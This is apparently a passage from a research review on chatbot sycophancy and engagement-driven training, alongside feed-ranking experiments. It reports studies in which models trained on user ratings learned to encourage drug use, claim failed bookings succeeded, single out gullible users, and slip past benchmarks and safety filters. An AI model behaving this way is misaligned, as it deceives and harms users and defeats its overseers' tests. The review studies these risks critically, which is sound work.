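A company that collected ratings would see only the lower half of this table, where the sycophantic chatbot looks like the better product. But the same conversations left people less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

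Whether this counts as harm depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the poster to be in the wrong, but nobody established fault in the live chats, where the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some of those people may have had nothing to apologize for, so the live result is better evidence that a chatbot's approval changes people's judgment than that it makes their judgment worse.

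People who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than a reply they believed was human, but it influenced them just as much.

### Against a neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but included no neutral condition, because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. So their results can't show how much of the difference came from people liking praise rather than disliking criticism.

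Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, created a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove the validating language from each reply. In one of their studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

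This preference is harder to dismiss than Cheng and colleagues' ratings because participants had tried the alternatives. It also suggests that people may return to a chatbot because they feel understood, regardless of how good its advice is.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. At the end, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had talked to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people they knew. Both groups spent as much time with other people. In a further study of 1,099 people, however, those who had a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who had a neutral conversation. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore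 have come from their disapproving chatbot, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found evidence on the other side in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the decisions of people who had consulted it were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had not, the opposite of what 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted. Apparently the useful information in its replies outweighed the slant.

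A second version, prompted to be more sycophantic, did less to bring people together than the ordinary one. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. There is weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again when that choice could have real consequences.

The two sets of results are compatible if people like some validation but not an unlimited amount. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as the average commercial model, so they tested whether people wanted even more sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The subject probably matters too, since someone choosing investments wants to choose well, while someone describing a breakup may mainly want sympathy. Under either explanation, a company that follows its users' preferences would have reason to make a chatbot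 flattering, but not excessively so.

### Whether people notice

If users could recognize flattery and disliked it, their ratings would correct the problem. They can recognize it when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's sycophancy ratings were 2.3 standard deviations higher for chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic than for less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. But these overall ratings had little to do with trust. People trusted a chatbot less if they found it fawning and more if they found it excited about their ideas. A company that selected for trust might therefore remove the fawning but keep the enthusiasm.

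People are worse at noticing sycophancy when they are busy with another task. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who worked on machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Some noticed a difference in style, but they did not notice when sycophancy had led them to rely on the chatbot too much. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory about the problem, the participant kept believing the theory and judged the chatbot unreliable. A thumbs-down from this participant would have trained a model not to make that correction. As a group, however, participants reported that the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that they felt more engaged in the task when using it.

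Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, covering 11 kinds of manipulation. Participants readily spotted a chatbot that claimed false authority, pushed a product or agreed without giving reasons. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or saw them as normal for a chatbot. Most people resisted a tactic once they saw it as deceptive. A smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or fun.

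Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Those who considered their chatbot more objective were also more influenced by its approval.

Some regular users learn to detect flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. People described giving ChatGPT a deliberately bad business plan to see whether it would object, asking the same question from opposite sides, or checking its praise against another chatbot. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, wanted to scream "Just answer the damn question directly". But some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out the affirmation and said it helped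 them. People who post about flattery are presumably more alert to it than most, so the study doesn't show how well the average user detects it.

### What a chatbot knows about its user

All the experiments so far used a chatbot that knew nothing about the person, but commercial chatbots increasingly store details from earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested the effect of this context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, about 90 questions each. They then had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without these conversations as context.

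The largest increases in agreement came from a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user. Adding one raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversation raised agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, so giving a model a memory does not necessarily make it agree more.

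The students also compared political explanations that two of the models wrote with and without the students' conversations as context. With that context, the explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed correctly for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

Some models became more agreeable even after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found otherwise when they tested 14 models with invented users. A matching profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a conversation with a different invented user also raised it. A long analytical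 text of the same general kind, but with no personality in it, slightly lowered inappropriate agreement.

Jain and colleagues' study suggests that experiments with a chatbot that has no history with the user underestimate how much agreement a regular user gets. Memory can increase agreement even without an engagement objective, since a company may add it only so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The study doesn't show that users reward the more agreeable advice, because it didn't ask the students whether they liked it.

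### Receptiveness or flattery?

A good adviser often softens criticism, for example by saying "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe your brother an apology". Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows you are willing to engage with a view you disagree with. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests of sycophancy penalize such language.

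Researchers took Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on four standard indicators of social sycophancy, which cover validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. A test built on these indicators can therefore register flattery when only the tone has changed.

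Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants the original and rewritten replies side by side, and people preferred the polite, receptive rewrites. Rewriting raised the quality ratings of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and those of chatbot replies, which were more receptive to begin with, by 0.13 points. Participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so they weren't simply siding with the poster.

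The researchers measured flattery of substance by presenting each dispute to a model twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A dispute scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less in the poster's version, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if the verdict didn't change. An average of 0.5 means no bias toward the user. For example, if the model blamed the poster less in 20 of 100 disputes, more in 10 and the same in 70, the average would be 0.55. Three leading models from 2026 scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

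These low scores cover only one kind of pressure. A model may treat both accounts alike and still give in when the user argues back. Tone can also affect substance. When the researchers told two of the models to be more receptive, the models' verdicts shifted toward the user, to 0.56 and 0.54.

#### What becomes of the earlier figures

The objection affects some of the earlier results much more than others. It doesn't apply to the finding that models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters, because Cheng and colleagues had the models give only a verdict in that test. The weakness of that finding is its human baseline of zero. On posts where both the forum's top comment and a model had blamed the poster, Isley and colleagues' participants still judged in 27% of cases that the poster was not in the wrong. Some of the models' 51% may therefore be reasonable disagreement with Reddit.

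The effects on people's willingness to apologize also mostly hold up, because the two kinds of reply in those experiments differed in their verdict, and in the imagined conflicts the researchers had matched their style. The evidence from the live chats is weaker, since a chatbot instructed to find someone's behavior "morally unacceptable" may also have been rude, and its tone could account for part of its lower ratings. The gain of 1.50 points from politeness alone is larger than any gain in quality ratings that Cheng and colleagues found, although people may rate two replies further apart when they see them side by side.

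Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot has a similar problem. It used no validating language, so it lacked ordinary courtesy as well as flattery, and some of the 54.6% may have been choosing kindness rather than agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored replies in the preference data on a scale that rates a soft challenge as closer to agreement than a strong one, so someone who preferred a tactful correction to a blunt one would count as preferring agreement. Their stricter measure counts only failures to challenge a claim that needed correcting. By that measure, the preferred replies failed only slightly more often than the rejected ones in two of the three collections, and about as often in the third.

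After these corrections, the evidence that people reward agreement is weaker for factual questions than the early figures suggested. It is still fairly strong for personal conflicts, where the verdict changed and people still rated the flattering verdict higher.

### From ratings to return visits

Paid participants know they are in a study, so ratings from ordinary use are also useful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could lead users to believe something false, let the chatbot make a moral judgment for them or act against their own values. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

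The researchers found that some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would still count as approval, and OpenAI used this type of rating in the reward for its April 2025 update. However, the link between thumbs-up ratings and risk is a correlation. Emotional conversations may draw more thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the risk, and only some users rate anything.

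Reactions can also change with longer use. During Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots lost much of their appeal, and their boost to people's mood shrank. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood over three weeks, and that this feeling grew more with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The first trial varied warmth and the second varied sycophancy, and a chatbot can have either trait without the other.

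None of these studies let people use a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Immediately after one conversation, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled 12 sessions over three weeks, which gave people the chance to drop out. About 84% of those who were assigned to a chatbot completed every session, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But participants received a bonus for finishing, which could easily have hidden a preference for one version that would show up in ordinary use.

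## Training experiments: what models learn when approval is the goal

People's preference for flattery changes a chatbot only if someone trains on that preference or selects for it. Several research teams have done this training themselves, choosing the objective and comparing the same model before and after. This removes much of the guesswork involved in a case like GPT-4o, but the experiments are less realistic. It would be unethical to let a chatbot practice manipulation on people who are trying to quit drugs, so in most of these experiments a second language model plays the user.

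### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They then trained it on simulated ratings in repeated rounds:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose circumstances another model has invented.
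2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become thumbs-down examples. A typical batch of 160 conversations gives ten of each.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The next round begins with the updated chatbot.

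The researchers ran this loop separately in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking | 2.91 → 8.28 |
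| Advice: the user is unsure about doing something risky | The user's good mood after taking the risk | To play down the dangers so that the user goes ahead | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Politics: the user's question hints at their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 → 9.62 |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. One trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. Another told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication wouldn't make much difference.

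The researchers never gave the chatbot examples of such replies to copy. Training could only reinforce what the chatbot happened to say, and at the start it said almost nothing harmful outside the advice setting. In the booking setting, the tool's error message included an instruction not to give the user false information, which the chatbot learned to disobey.

Some learned behavior carried over to other tasks. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.91 to 7.68.

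### Singling out the users who reward it

Most people would presumably give a thumbs-down to a therapist who recommended heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users "gameable". These users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful impulses, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily swayed by the therapist and the others as independent.

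The chatbot learned to treat gullible and independent users differently. The researchers gave it two versions of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and wife. Only the character traits in the profile differed. The chatbot helped the independent owner look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he should shout more.

| Chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
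|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

These ratings explain why targeting emerged. In a population with 2% gameable users, the original chatbot would have an average rating of 0.02 × 4.30 + 0.98 × 6.79 = 6.74. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would average about 1.56, while the selective one would average 7.13. A company watching the average would see what looked like a modest improvement.

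By the same arithmetic, the company gains little from the harm. Higher ratings from gameable users contribute only 0.02 × 2.20, or about 0.04, of the 0.39-point rise. The rest comes from higher ratings by everyone else. As with Facebook's angry reactions, a company that knew about the bad behavior could eliminate it with almost no drop in the metric it tracks.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clue that distinguished them. When the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them faster than it had with descriptions of their character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. The chatbot also learned to target gameable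 users from subtle differences in wording, or with no initial difference, provided it could see the user's response to its first message. Under those harder conditions, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were about 20% of those with other users.

Commercial chatbots that remember their users have many such clues. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

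### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy benchmark measures how much a hint from the user changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. Higher scores are worse on all three benchmarks.

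| Therapy chatbot | Quiz hints | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of its users looked no worse than the original in tests. The tests contain no vulnerable people asking for permission to relapse, so nothing in them triggers the behavior. Reading a random sample of real conversations might not help much either, because if 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who read 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

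The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even for an invented user whose doctors were certain that the drug would kill him. In one case the chatbot wrote that it would validate a user's beliefs so that he would keep coming back to therapy, which sounds like an engagement strategy. The traces are better evidence that training distorted the chatbot's explanations than that it had formed a plan, because the instructions had repeatedly pressed it to look for deeper motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer.

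### Fixes that helped and fixes that backfired

Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round, as companies would probably do anyway, did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It improved the public test scores, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

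Filtering conversations before training did better. GPT-4o-mini screened each one and vetoed those that were harmful, so a high rating could no longer reinforce them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly best across the four settings.

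The filters failed in two ways. In therapy and politics, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. In booking, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful reservations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user never learned about the failure, so they had no reason to complain.

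The researchers had instructed the filter to count concealing an error as deception, but it still missed many of these nudges. A stronger model might catch more, since GPT-4o-mini was small even at the time. But any filter of this kind leaves the reward for misleading the user in place, so training will favor whatever misleading behavior the filter can't detect.

### Competing for an audience

A company's chatbot may also have to please an audience more than a rival chatbot does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted the models to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, and to stay faithful to the source.

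For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people, who commented on both and picked one. The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. It minimizes

L₁ = −log π(m\* | a)

where a is the source material, m\* is the winning version together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that text. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience said:

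L₂ = L₁ − λ × [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, t₁ to t₂₀ are the comments, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the comments count. The idea is that the model can learn from comments which part of a pitch worked, since a vote shows only which pitch won.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages per task for unwanted behavior. These are the results for text feedback, in percent.

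| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the untrained model | 50.5 | 55.9 |
| | Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| | Statements with populist language | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| | Statements with invented figures | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media | Contests won | 57.5 | 52.4 |
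| | Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| | Posts with invented figures | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

The paper's best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is the increase for Qwen in the last row, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell by 29% in the same task, although its posts also became more popular. "Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that the source did not contain. A post counted if it gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, but a false story with no numbers would not.

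The abstract also pairs some figures that come from different runs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, and the rise in deception came from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes came from Llama, while the rises in disinformation and populism came from Qwen.

#### Whether the deception won the contests

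Most behaviors on the list became more common, so the experiment supports the claim that training for popularity can make a model less honest. It is weaker evidence that the audience rewarded dishonesty. Llama's share of misleading pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same assumption would account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of deception, the models won mainly by writing more appealing text.

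The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou's main audience consisted of short biographies, some of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The models again won more contests, and populism and misrepresentation again rose. But invented numbers in elections did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

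Real people judged only the sales pitches. In an online survey, 38 participants compared Llama's pitches for 49 products from before and after training with text feedback, and they chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience's figure was very close, at 55.9%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini is a reasonable stand-in for shoppers reading product descriptions. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each participant made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report. Participants saw only the pitches, so they could not have noticed a false claim about the product.

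### Pressing models with instructions

An operator can push a model toward engagement with instructions alone, as xAI did when it wrote jealousy into its character Ani. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such instructions affect stronger models. In its standard test, 13 models advised a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as purchases, careers and emotional troubles. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics.

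The researchers then reran the scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 under two kinds of extra instruction. One told the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. The other gave it a goal such as steering the user toward a particular option, keeping the dialogue going or making the user more dependent.

DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both kinds of instruction. Under the goal-driven instructions, its score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, and the simulated user became less able to resist. Under the instruction to respect autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. With GPT-5.4, the user's resistance hardly changed under either kind of instruction. The effect of an engagement goal in the system prompt can therefore vary greatly between models.

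DeepSeek-V3.2 may have responded more to the benign instruction because the ordinary test was not neutral. Its prompt already gives the model a "hidden KPI" and a list of the user's vulnerabilities. The goal-driven condition also mixes several aims, so it can't isolate the effect of telling a model to prolong a conversation.

The scores are rough. The researchers told GPT-4o, which played the user, to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant hit a weak point. They also told the judge to award points for signs as slight as one extra sympathetic sentence. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.459). The contrast between the two models is more reliable than either model's score, because both faced the same scripted user and judge.

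### How much sycophancy comes from approval

In all of these experiments, researchers put pressure on a finished chatbot. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic models already are before preference training. It used three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, models that had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

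One of the models, OLMo 3, shows the pattern on a test of social flattery, where its score rose from 53% after learning to predict text to 84% after imitating example answers and 88% after preference training. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, its largest later increase, from 82% to 94%, came in a final stage designed to reward verifiable answers rather than approval.

This casts doubt on the common view that user approval is the main source of sycophancy. If the example answers cause it, the developers' choice of data is at fault. The evidence on even earlier training stages conflicts. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage.

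This mixture of rises and falls is what we would expect if optimization increases agreement only where the reward favors it, as Shapira and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues studied preference training on fixed collections of compared replies, so they did not test what happens when a company adds live thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or selects for return visits.

### What simulated users can establish

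The gameable users in the therapy experiment rewarded encouragement because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment can't show whether real people would do the same, or how many. It does show that if some users do, ordinary training can turn a well-behaved model into one that finds and exploits them. A developer might have expected safety training, or more sensible feedback from the other 98% of users, to prevent this.

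Anthropic's study of Claude.ai suggests that such users could make up much less than 2% of a real product's users. The most common severe problem in the study occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although that figure counts conversations rather than users. With fewer examples to learn from, a model might not learn the pattern at all. A product with hundreds of millions of users would produce more examples, but also many more ordinary conversations that could displace them among the best rated.

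Simulated users are also easier to deceive because they never experience the consequences. Someone whose chatbot invented a dinner reservation will find out at the restaurant and may never use it again, but a simulated user gives a rating before that could happen. Conversations in these settings lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became too unstable to reveal any additional harm. So these experiments apply to immediate ratings, and none trained a model on whether people came back. El and Zou make a related point that real users could check fabricated claims and punish them.

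Some evidence from real people is consistent with these results. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people of wrong answers. They also note that a chatbot on a platform run by Chai, which trained its models on its users' behavior, reportedly encouraged a vulnerable person to harm himself. They think the published screenshots resemble their own chatbots' replies, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the training was the cause.

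Meta's work shows how a large company may use such feedback less directly. Nie and colleagues built models to predict five user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only these two in the end, and only to choose which replies to train on. Trained annotators' choices remained the main reward, because user reactions were noisy even after heavy filtering. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, was rewarded only for its users' approval. OpenAI's April 2025 update fell between the two, since it used thumbs-up ratings as one of several reward signals.

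### From small models to deployed ones

The models trained in these experiments are far weaker than the chatbots most people now use. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behavior in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one small model. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A more capable model should also be better at identifying which users will reward it.

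Capable models may also be harder to corrupt. In the CogManip test, four of the five most capable models also had the highest manipulation scores. The exception was GPT-5.4, the second most capable, and Yue and colleagues suggest that its developer's safety training may be the reason. But they tested how it responded to instructions, and a model that ignores a manipulative prompt could still learn to manipulate if its developer rewarded manipulation for thousands of training steps.

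A good result in one setting is also a poor guide to behavior in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between rankings in different environments was 0.055, close to zero. Instructions and incentives were the main causes of manipulation where a model could gain by misrepresenting its future actions, while task difficulty did more to produce false statements about facts.

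That result may still be consistent with the chatbot that learned to give risky advice and then lied about bookings, because Williams and colleagues tracked one model as training changed it, while Zaman and colleagues compared different released models. Training for approval may push a model toward manipulation in several settings at once, even if its manipulation rate in one setting is a poor predictor of how it ranks against other models in another. To find out whether its own product has learned to exploit anyone, a developer would have to test it on conversations like those used in training, including the rare ones. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they don't have those conversations.

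## Trials of countermeasures: changing the objective, the tests or the product

Trials of countermeasures can test two predictions. If an engagement objective causes a behavior, weakening the objective should make the behavior less common, and if the behavior increases engagement, removing it should reduce engagement. Most of the good trials concern feeds, because researchers can rearrange a person's feed with a browser extension without the platform's permission, whereas only OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT.

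### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues had 742 people install an extension on their desktop browsers for *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The extension recorded their activity for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without notice. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to put someone off the discussion. Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies in this group's browsers.

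| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Index of engagement on all three platforms | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (9.2%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (6%) |
| Time on 38 related websites, where nothing was hidden | +1.8 minutes a day (22%) |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote | −30% on Facebook, −25% on Twitter |

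Toxic posts had therefore been increasing activity and ad revenue on the platforms. The researchers estimated the lost ad revenue at $440 for the whole experiment, or about 60 cents per participant, which would be a substantial sum for a company with billions of users. Participants also spent more time on other social media, so a company that reduces toxic posts when its competitors don't may lose some users to them.

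Facebook, by contrast, lost no activity when it set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. That change only stopped one button from promoting posts, while the extension removed hostile posts and comments, along with the arguments people might have followed underneath them.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people to address the possible objection that hiding any 7% of a feed would make it less absorbing. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so.

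To find out whether people minded seeing such posts, the researchers also asked them how much they would want to be paid to read similar ones again. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They wanted about the same for a post with profanity as for the clean version, and they found the profane post more entertaining.

#### An unexpected cost

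Some of the same researchers later tested whether hiding toxic posts improves mental health among 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among users for whom the extension had hidden toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

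Unlike the first experiment, this one had a control group, for whom the extension hid the same fraction of posts at random. Their mental health did not change. Hiding toxic posts had its largest effect on loneliness, at 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers think that toxic posts often come from people the user knows or from the user's own political side, so hiding them cuts the user off from what their circle is arguing about. Consistent with this, there was almost no harm among people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics rather than friendships.

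One surprising result from 664 people is not enough to base policy on. A much larger trial of alternative rankings, including one that moved toxic posts down the feed, found no effect on well-being. But if the smaller study's result holds up, some of the activity that platforms lose by hiding toxic posts had some value to users.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A gentler remedy is to reorder posts without removing any. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues showed 585 people mock-ups of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced the odds of people choosing to read it by about 40%, but did not significantly change how they rated its relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

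*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) reports an experiment that reordered participants' feeds on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

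After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, where people would see them only if they scrolled that far. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day. Each experiment had a separate comparison group whose feeds were not altered.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
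|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Posts reshared, comparison group and treated group | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |
| Posts liked, comparison group and treated group | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |

The results in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. A change of 2.1 points equals about three years of the decades-long cooling in Americans' feelings toward the other party. The effects on anger and sadness did not last, since participants reported no difference in a survey after the experiment.

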